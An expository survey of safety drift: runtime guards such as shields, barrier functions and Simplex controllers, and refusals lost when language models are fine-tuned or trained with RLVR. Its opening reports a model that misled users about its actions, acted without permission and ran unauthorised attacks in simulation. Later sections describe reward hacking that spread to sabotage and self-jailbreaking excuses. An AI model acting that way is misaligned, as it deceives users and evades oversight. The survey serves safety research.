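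Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, so a test of ability alone would have favoured its release.

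These details do not show that safety drift was the cause. Jackson gives no test scores, pass mark or number of trials, and does not explain how OpenAI trained the model. Further training may have eroded safe behaviour that the predecessor had, or the two models may have differed for other reasons. It is also unclear whether the predecessor met a defined limit on either behaviour.

Keeping the old model is safe only if that model behaves safely. On the day the cancellation became public, the AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

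Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but argues that a private company should not make it alone, since cancelling a release costs money and competitors may be less careful. Statistics are another reason for outside oversight, since a developer can weaken a test by lowering the pass mark after seeing the results or by training new versions until one passes. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for deception, but outsiders can't judge how much a pass means without also knowing how many versions OpenAI tested.

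A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Jackson points to several incidents in which OpenAI's agents targeted outside organisations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, places alignment testing at the stage of internal use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

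## Guards outside the learned policy

A guard checks each action while the system is running, just before the action takes effect, and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the policy outputs action a in state s, the system executes G(s,a), where G is the guard's rule. As long as G returns only safe actions, the system stays within its limit for every value of the policy's parameters θ. An update to θ can therefore change how often the guard intervenes, but not whether unsafe actions get through.

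SafeAdapt's certificate also holds for any reward, but computing it requires a detailed analysis of the network. A guard needs no information about the network, though it has to run whenever the system does, and engineers need a reliable way to recognise unsafe actions.

### Action masks and shields

The simplest guard is an action mask, which sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes the rule, which amounts to

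π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s,a) / Z

where S(s,a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over. In cell (3,3) of the frozen lake, the example policy moved right, into the hole, with probability 0.22. With a mask, that probability is zero, down rises to 0.79, and left and up rise to 0.11 each. The fall would still have a probability of zero if an update raised the policy's own figure to 0.99.

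A mask based on the unsafe-action labels looks only one step ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield that looks as far ahead as necessary. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The engineer supplies a formal safety limit and an abstract model of the environment. The model can be much coarser than the real environment, but it must allow for everything that could really happen. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment:

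1. Mark every state that breaks the limit as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if every action there could lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat the second step until no new states are lost.
4. In the remaining states, permit only actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

On slippery ice, the shield excludes cell (2,3) because no action there is safe. It then excludes cell (3,3), where the only move that avoids the hole can slip up into (2,3). The exclusions spread until only the top row of the lake remains. There the shield permits only moving up, which leaves the player in place or slides them sideways, so the player never falls but also never reaches the goal. The shield is correct, because every route to the goal carries some risk. An engineer who wants the player to cross has to accept a small probability of falling.

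Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the policy, where it lists the safe actions the policy can choose from, or after the policy, where it corrects unsafe choices. In both positions, the shield interferes only with actions that could endanger safety.

### Control barrier functions

For robots with continuous positions and speeds, engineers often use a control barrier function h. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The guard permits only actions that satisfy

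ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall does too, so h never becomes negative.

Suppose a delivery robot is x metres from a cliff edge, moving towards it at speed v, and can brake at up to b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a suitable barrier function is

h = x − v²/(2b)

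If a is the robot's acceleration, then ḣ = −v − v·a/b, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b · (αh/v − 1)

With b = 2 metres per second squared, α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 4 metres per second, the stopping distance is 4 metres and the limits are:

| Distance to the edge | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16 | 2 |
| 12 m | 8 | 0 |
| 8 m | 4 | −1 |
| 4 m | 0 | −2 |

The guard never requires harder braking than the brakes can provide, because the limit is −b when h is zero. A simpler function, h = x, would not account for the time the robot needs to stop.

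### Projection to the nearest safe action

A barrier condition determines which actions are safe. Projection then chooses the safe action closest to the policy's output u:

Φ(s,u) = the safe action ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖²

If the robot's policy outputs an acceleration of 2 at 8 metres from the edge, the guard executes −1, the closest safe action. An output of −1.5 is already safe, so the guard leaves it unchanged. The set of safe actions should be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Otherwise two safe actions could be equally close to the policy's output.

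Finding the nearest safe action can take time. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses barrier functions and projection to stop robots from colliding. Every pair of robots adds a constraint, so the calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots but 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between control steps. The guard also has to gather every robot's position before it can start the calculation.

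### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture avoids this calculation by keeping a second controller ready. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller (which can be a learned policy), a simpler controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. The module lets the learned policy's action through only if the simpler controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.

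For the delivery robot, the simple controller could brake fully. Suppose the module checks every half-second and the policy keeps the speed at 4 metres per second. The robot covers 2 metres between checks and needs 4 metres to stop, so the module lets it continue until it is less than 6 metres from the edge. The barrier function would intervene earlier, forbidding acceleration at 12 metres and requiring braking at 8.

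Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, found advantages in intervening this late. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with various guards or none. Simplex guards with a safe region defined in advance worked best for training. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that these guards leave the policy more freedom to explore than barrier filters do.

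### Training with the guard in place

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a policy behind a projection guard. In safe environment RL, the training program treats the guard as part of the environment. If the policy outputs 2 and the guard replaces it with −1, the program records the outcome as the result of choosing 2. In safe policy RL, the guard is the last layer of the policy, and the program computes gradients through it.

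The best achievable return is provably the same with both approaches. For some algorithms that sample their actions, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), the two approaches also produce identical updates, because their value network estimates the worth of states and does not take the action as an input. The theory does not cover modified methods such as PPO.

The approaches differ for deterministic policies, which output a single action in each state, because of action aliasing, where the guard replaces several unsafe actions with the same safe one. At 8 metres from the edge, it replaces outputs of 2, 1 and 0 with −1, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. In safe environment RL, a perfect value network would give all three the same value, so its gradient would be zero and training would not move the policy towards −1. In safe policy RL, the guard's gradient is zero, with the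 same effect. If the robot also steers, the gradient disappears only in the direction straight towards the safety boundary.

Real value networks are imperfect and may still have a useful slope, whereas the guard's slope is exactly zero in that direction. Aliasing should therefore do more damage in safe policy RL. Three remedies penalise the distance between the policy's output and the safe action:

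- **A reward penalty** subtracts w · ‖u − ũ‖² from the reward in safe environment RL. With w = 1, an output of 2 costs 9 points and an output of 0 costs 1, so the policy has a reason to move towards −1.
- **A per-sample loss** adds the squared distance directly to the training loss in safe policy RL. It can pull the policy to the edge of the safe set but no further.
- **A penalty critic**, which Markgraf and colleagues propose for safe policy RL, is a second value network that predicts future penalties. It can lead the policy into the interior of the safe set.

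The experiments used A2C and a deterministic algorithm called TD3 on a pendulum, a simulated drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs for each method. As the theory predicts, safe policy RL and safe environment RL gave the same results for A2C. With TD3 and no remedy, safe policy RL was slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, and several runs failed to converge. With the remedies, at least one version of safe policy RL matched or beat penalised safe environment RL on every task. Safe policy RL also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

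The main comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, which favours methods that depend on careful tuning. On the pendulum task, large weights badly hurt safe environment RL, while the per-sample loss worked well across the range of weights. Markgraf and colleagues recommend plain safe environment RL as a strong starting point, especially where the penalty is hard to scale. They recommend an improved version of safe policy RL when the gain in performance justifies the extra computation.

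### AutoSafe

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, are less favourable to late intervention than Hamilton and colleagues, although one of them, Lui Sha, described Simplex in 2001. They argue that sudden switches between controllers disrupt learning. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the learned action with the simple controller's action:

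executed action = (1 − λ) · learned action + λ · safe action

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

Blending begins later when p is larger. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 with p = 1 and 0.08 with p = 5. Blending also reduces the random variation the policy uses to explore, so the robot tries fewer unusual actions near danger. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) had already proposed a weighted combination of the two controllers.

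AutoSafe learns p together with the policy, from the same reward, so an update can delay the blending within the range that the engineers allow for p. However, λ is always 1 at the boundary, whatever the value of p, so an update cannot remove the final switch to the simple controller.

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe with a Simplex controller as its fallback. The table gives the average return and the average number of safety violations over five runs, written as return / violations.

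| Task | No guard | Barrier filter | Simplex | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479 / 74 | 448 / 44 | 385 / 0 | 478 / 0 |
| Glucose control | −155 / 24 | −143 / 13 | −124 / 0 | −131 / 0 |
| Drone | 0.6 / 2,437 | 132 / 877 | 17.5 / 50 | 741 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 602 / 1,896 | 13 / 17,502 | 1,881 / 0.2 | 2,015 / 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations. Its advantage was large on the drone, but on the four-legged robot its lead in return over Simplex was well within the spread between runs. Simplex had 50 violations on the drone, so switching at the last moment left too little margin. On the four-legged robot, the barrier filter had about nine times as many violations as no guard, despite the theory behind such filters.

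In another test, the task conflicted with the guard. The simple controller steered a cart towards position 0, while the reward favoured a position up to 0.2 metres away. With hard switching, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the value network's errors grew. With AutoSafe, the average λ kept falling as the policy learned to stay safe. Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole in three runs, with a small onboard computer choosing actions 50 times a second. AutoSafe depends on a good enough model of the system, and moving obstacles may require a new safe region.

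### Turning a cost budget into limits for single steps

These guards need a limit on individual states or actions, but many safety limits bound a total cost. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts such a bound into step limits. The method, CPSS (Constraint Projection Safety Shield), divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps:

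τ_t = g · (B − C_t) / (T − t + ε)

B is the budget, C_t is the cost so far, T is the length of the episode, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If an action's cost exceeds τ_t, the guard executes a fallback action.

With a budget of 10 over 100 steps and g = 1, the first limit is 0.1. If the first 50 steps use 8 of the budget, the limit falls to 0.04. If they use none of it, the limit rises to 0.2.

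Tomashevskiy proves that every executed action meets its limit if a suitable fallback always exists, and also that the total cost stays within the budget if the step limits add up to no more than the budget. This second condition often fails, because unspent budget raises the later limits, but the total still stays within the budget because no step may cost more than what remains. The fallback assumption is the weaker point, since a car that has used up its budget in dense traffic may have no zero-cost action.

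A third theorem bounds how much the guard can reduce the return. If the guard intervenes on at most 5 per cent of steps, and each intervention changes the reward by at most 1, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the return changes by at most 5. The proof includes only the immediate change in reward, not later effects such as a car missing its chance to merge because it braked.

In four driving simulations, adding CPSS to a DQN reduced the average collision rate from 8.22 to 0.69 per cent. Some collisions remained because the cost measures closeness to other vehicles or the edge of the road, which only approximates the risk of a crash. Under the largest traffic change in the merging task, the rate fell only from 2.54 to 1.98 per cent. The experiments compared CPSS only with an unguarded DQN, so they do not show that adjusting the limit works better than keeping it fixed. The detailed figures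 may also contain copying errors, because the standard deviations in the merging task are identical for collision rate, proximity risk and distance.

### Drift behind the guard

The main objection to guards is that they can hide safety drift until the guard fails or somebody reuses the policy without it. Training behind a guard can encourage this problem because, without a penalty for interventions, the policy earns the same reward for an unsafe output as for the safe action that replaces it. The guard also keeps accidents out of the training data, much as successful avoidance did in Lipton and colleagues' experiments. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated robots behind a guard with soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm. Without the guard, the trained robots collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes.

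Hamilton and colleagues also tested their agents with the guard on and off. These are the success rates for PPO agents trained behind one kind of Simplex guard, with and without a small penalty for each intervention:

| Task | Penalty | Guard on | Guard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
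| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

How much the agents depended on the guard varied with the task and the random seed. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not reliably prevent it. These failures are not strictly drift, because the agents had never been safe without a guard. But they show that safe behaviour with a guard in place is poor evidence that the policy itself is safe.

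Hidden drift matters even if nobody removes the guard, because no guard is perfect. Suppose a guard misses one unsafe action in 1,000, at random. If the policy outputs an unsafe action once in 10,000 steps, one gets through every 10 million steps on average. If drift raises the policy's rate to one step in ten, one gets through every 10,000 steps.

Some researchers reply that the guard should stay in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used behind the same filter can eventually perform as well as one whose training accounts for the safety limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training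 and in use, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. These arguments do not apply when the guard fails.

Counting the guard's interventions can reveal hidden drift, but the count may also rise after an update because the tasks or the guard changed. The intervention rate can be high even when the system looks safe. In one test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the guard intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. A low count is less informative because the policy may not have reached the states where it has become unsafe. Developers who test the policy with the guard off should therefore start it in those states.

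Designers can also train the policy on the guard's corrections. When a Simplex guard rejects an action, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds that action to the training data with a penalty. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours training on the actions the safe controller takes while in charge, because this avoids simulating what the rejected action would have done.

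Training on corrections recorded in use may not be enough to make a policy safe without its guard, because a good guard keeps the system away from the most dangerous states. In the two-dimensional docking task, Hamilton and colleagues' agents trained on corrected actions still did worse without the guard. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, calculate what the guard would do there, and train the policy to do the same. They combine this with an algorithm that learns only from the safe actions the robots actually took.

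For robots that can set their speed directly, small errors provably do not build up. If the policy exceeds the speed allowed by the barrier condition by at most ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 0.5 per second and an error of 0.1 metres per second, the robot goes at most 0.2 metres past the boundary, so widening the safety margin by that distance prevents a collision.

With local sensing and no guard, the trained robots had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. Adding the artificial states to SAC's training also reduced collisions to zero in the setting where SAC had produced them in 98.3 per cent of episodes. However, when Gadipudi and colleagues ran 16 robots on a policy trained with three, their full method had collisions in 7 per cent of episodes. The policy can also still drift, so later updates would have to include the guard's corrections again.

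Another method removes the guard gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent receives penalties for some of its own mistakes. This works in a simulator, or when the shield is overcautious and a mistake does little harm.

### When the guard itself decays

A guard can become unsafe without any change to its program. Suppose the road to the cliff is wet and the delivery robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. It now needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. A Simplex guard that starts braking 6 metres from the edge would let it go over at 2 metres per second. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes barrier functions that adjust to such changes in control limits.

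Simplified models cause similar errors from the start. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) notes that valid barrier functions are hard to construct for complex machines. It studies policies trained on a simplified drone model that can tilt instantly. On the full drone, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls in proportion to the drone's error in following tilt commands.

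Learned guards can also forget. *FAITH* (2026) trains its safety filter separately from the task policy and keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moves, which would otherwise disappear from the filter's training data as the policy improved.

A guard that reads the policy's internal representations has a more direct weakness, because every update to the policy can change the guard's input. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They trained linear classifiers on embeddings from two Qwen models, then altered the embeddings to imitate an update.

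The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, fell from 85 per cent to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80 per cent confident in 72 per cent of its errors. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

The study describes the change that caused this collapse as a shift of about one degree, but its own formula for random noise gives about 31 degrees. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, while the original embedding has a length of 1.

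Sahoo and colleagues also report a similar collapse after adding the same small vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because the change should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact, and ROC-AUC depends only on that order. The researchers also acknowledge that real updates may alter embeddings differently from their simulations, so the experiment shows how such a guard could fail, but not how often real updates make it fail.

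Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining these classifiers with every model update and testing them on newly labelled examples. A classifier that reads only the model's text would not depend on the model's embeddings, but an update could still change the text's style enough to cause errors.

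## Safety drift in language models

A robot's guard needs a rule that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, but nobody has such a rule for text. A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. Few tokens are harmful on their own, since the same word can appear in a safety warning and in instructions for a crime. Nobody can list the dangerous states either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens.

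### Stating a limit for text

Developers therefore set limits on whole answers. A limit might require a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a fixed collection, with a second model judging the answers. Whether the model meets the limit depends partly on what the second model counts as a refusal.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) uses a judge to score answers from 1 to 5 and counts every score of 2 or more as harmful. A single useful detail in an otherwise unhelpful answer is enough for a 2. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues) uses a classifier whose instructions exclude vague or very short instances of harm. The same answer could therefore count as harmful in the first study but not in the second.

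Automatic judges also make mistakes. Nikkumbh and colleagues labelled 120 answers by hand, 30 in each of four languages, and compared four automatic judges with these labels. Only the judge they used for their main results agreed with at least 24 of the 30 Korean labels. Another judge agreed with 11 of the 30 English labels.

If a judge's error rates stay the same before and after an update, they distort the measured level of safety more than the measured change. But an update can also alter the error rates. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. The measured rate of unsafe answers is 6.5 per cent. If fine-tuning changes only the model's style, and the judge now flags 10 per cent of safe answers, the measured rate rises to 11.4 per cent with no change in safety.

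A limit on harmful answers needs to come with a limit on unnecessary refusals, because a model can meet the first by refusing every request.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, making one pass through the data each time. The model's average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts fell in 15 of 16 cases. The table gives the change in percentage points.

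| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code hardly affected Qwen3 but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but a developer clearly can't predict how many refusals a model will lose from the subject of the data alone. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, which covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, also describes the changes in safety as unpredictable.

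Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can also weaken refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained chat models on 5,000 real messages from booking support. The average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6 per cent to single digits, and the drop was largest when the messages contained personal information. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within just five gradient steps.

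Drift can appear in a language absent from the new data. When Nikkumbh and colleagues removed all Korean examples from their training set, the judge still flagged about 18 per cent of the Korean answers to harmful requests, compared with 5.2 per cent before training. With the original mixture of languages, the judge detected no rise in English, so an English-only test would have missed the problem. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a study of nine languages, found that compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings.

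Safety training may be easier to lose than other training. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a Llama 2 model on pairs of tasks in both orders. One pair combined school science questions with questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 43 percentage points when the model was trained on science second, while accuracy on science fell by only 1 point in the reverse order. These tests measure whether a model answers safety questions correctly, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

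Their explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. If training on the first task has reached a minimum, a later parameter change Δθ raises that task's loss by at most about

½ · ρ · ‖Δθ‖²

where ρ is the largest curvature of the loss at the minimum. A sharp minimum has a large ρ, so a small change in parameters can do more damage. Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper minima than the other tasks, and these were also the two that the model forgot most. With only six tasks, this is suggestive evidence.

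### A theory of drift under verifiable rewards

The mild safety losses from maths training in Seth and colleagues' table came from supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues study another way to teach maths or code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a reward of 1 if a program confirms its answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution, and 0 otherwise. The objective also includes a KL penalty of strength β.

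They model each answer in two stages. The policy first selects a token path r, a general pattern of answering, and then writes the tokens. For a given prompt, each path has a fixed success rate g(r) and safety rate s(r). Training can change how often the policy uses a path, but not these rates.

The best policy follows the same exponential formula as under any KL penalty, with each path weighted by

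w(r) = exp( g(r) / β )

If E denotes an average over the original policy's paths, the new safety rate is E[s · w] / E[w]. The covariance Cov(s,w) is defined as E[s · w] − E[s] · E[w], so subtracting the old safety rate E[s] leaves

change in safety = Cov(s,w) / E[w]

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof shows that it is exact. Safety falls when the more successful paths tend to be less safe.

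Suppose a coding assistant can take a careful path, which is always safe and succeeds half the time, or an unsafe path, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Before training, it takes the careful path in 95 per cent of cases.

| β | w for the careful path | w for the unsafe path | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 8,103 | 26% |

At β = 0.1, the covariance is −378 and the average weight is 546. Their ratio is −0.69, so safety falls from 95 to 26 per cent. If the unsafe path succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the same training would raise safety to 99.9 per cent.

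Cho and colleagues prove that safety does not change if success and safety are statistically independent. In the example, independence would mean that both paths succeed equally often. With more paths, the safe ones could differ in how often they succeed, as long as the unsafe ones had the same mixture of success rates. Training would then favour the more successful paths of both kinds and leave the safe share at 95 per cent, whatever the value of β.

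Without independence, the theory guarantees little. Cho and colleagues prove that the loss is at most the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between policies. In the example, this limit is 10 percentage points at β = 1, where the real loss is 2.3 points. At β = 0.1 the limit is 317 points, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100.

Their training used β = 0.001 for the larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. At 0.0001, an advantage of just 0.03 percentage points in success would raise an unsafe path's probability from 5 to 50 per cent at the optimum. Their models probably stopped well short of that optimum, since the training recipe includes early stopping. The formula is therefore a better guide to which way the reward pushes safety than to how far a real model will move.

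The derivation also finds the best policy for each prompt separately, as if the model were a table with one entry per prompt. It therefore leaves out how training on maths problems can change responses to unrelated harmful requests. Cho and colleagues suggest that independence holds when the reward is zero outside the target task. But harmful requests do not appear in the maths training data, so neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts on them directly. The theory is more informative about rewarded drift, where unsafe behaviour helps with the task.

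Cheating on coding tasks is a likely case of safety drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to earn rewards by cheating in real coding environments. The model then behaved badly on six tests, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on chat prompts made the chat results look good, but the problem persisted when the model worked as an agent. Although a program could verify the reward in these environments, success and safety were not independent.

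### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on maths or code. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points with RLVR and rose by about 25 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the results for the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

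| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion | RLVR on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Maths, 7 billion | RLVR on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Pretrained, 7 billion | RLVR on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 billion | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 billion | RLVR on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, 32 billion | RLVR on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
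| Instruction-tuned, 32 billion | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, 32 billion | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from the maths model, which gave harmful answers to most of these prompts before training and so had little safe behaviour to lose. Across the five collections, the other four RLVR models became about 2.4 percentage points more harmful on average. The 5.8-point rise for the 32-billion-parameter model in the table is well outside sampling error. RLVR therefore caused some drift in these experiments, though far less than supervised fine-tuning did.

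The supervised models also improved much more. On a set of 500 competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent with RLVR, but to 93.2 and 91.6 per cent with the two supervised methods. A fair comparison would need models that had improved by the same amount. Shenfeld and colleagues made such a comparison in *RL's Razor* and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but they measured general abilities, not refusals.

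### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach report much larger losses of safety after training on harmless data. They tested nine reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on 313 harmful requests. The models these were trained from gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time. After training on maths, code or similar subjects, the rates were between 60 and 95 per cent.

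In many of these failures, the model first identified the request as harmful in its chain of thought and then produced an excuse for answering it, such as an innocent purpose the user never mentioned. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because nobody had tried to trick the model. It accounted for between 20 and 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The excuses did not come directly from the training data. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 training examples for one model, s1.1, for the most common phrases in the excuses and found none.

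The models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them whether the same requests were safe, the models answered correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time. This differs from forgetting that erases the relevant knowledge, but it still counts as safety drift if a model stayed within the limit before training, because the limit applies to the model's behaviour.

To find out whether the excuses mattered, the researchers examined the activations of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. They identified one direction associated with compliance and another with perceived harmfulness. After an excuse, the compliance score rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the same sentence without the excuse, both scores barely changed. Pushing the activations back towards harmfulness after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

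A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from the beginning with 50 extra examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. The new model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and did as well as before on maths and science. Excuses still appeared in about 37 per cent of its safe answers, but the model refused anyway. A monitor that checked only for excuses in the chain of thought would therefore raise many false alarms on this model.

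### Can both results be right?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the models were trained. Five of Yong and Bach's nine models learned through supervised fine-tuning alone, and a sixth combined it with reinforcement learning. Both studies tested the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 and found that it had become much less safe. Cho and colleagues measured harmful rates of 20 to 50 per cent for it, depending on the collection. These rates are lower than Yong and Bach's, but Cho and colleagues also used a less strict judge.

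The disagreement is about models trained only with reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach put two models in this group, but they note in their appendix that one of them, Nemotron, started from a model that had already had supervised training on reasoning. Nemotron's failures could come from that earlier training.

The other, UniReason, is better evidence against a general claim that reinforcement learning preserves safety. But Yong and Bach say only that it was trained from Qwen3, which has both a pretrained version and a version tuned for conversation. If training began from the tuned version, the result shows that reinforcement learning on maths can cause severe drift. The pretrained version, however, may have refused few harmful requests even before this training.

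The two studies' findings on supervised training are therefore compatible, but the risk from reinforcement learning remains uncertain. An experiment could resolve much of that uncertainty by training copies of one safe model with each method to the same level of skill, then testing them on the same prompts with the same judge.

### What keeps refusals in place

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested six methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without it forgetting earlier ones. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned the model on maths problems, film reviews or Python code.

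EWC, as in the robot experiments, penalises changes to important parameters. The other five methods work as follows:

- **Dark experience replay (DER)** stores safety prompts with the safe model's token scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores.
- **Refresh** replays stored safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.
- **A-GEM** removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples.
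- **Learning without forgetting (LwF)** keeps the model's final activations on the new data close to those of the safe model, so it needs no stored safety data.
- **MagMax** combines the changes from safety training and task training, keeping the larger one for each parameter.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, followed by its accuracy on the new task.

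| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
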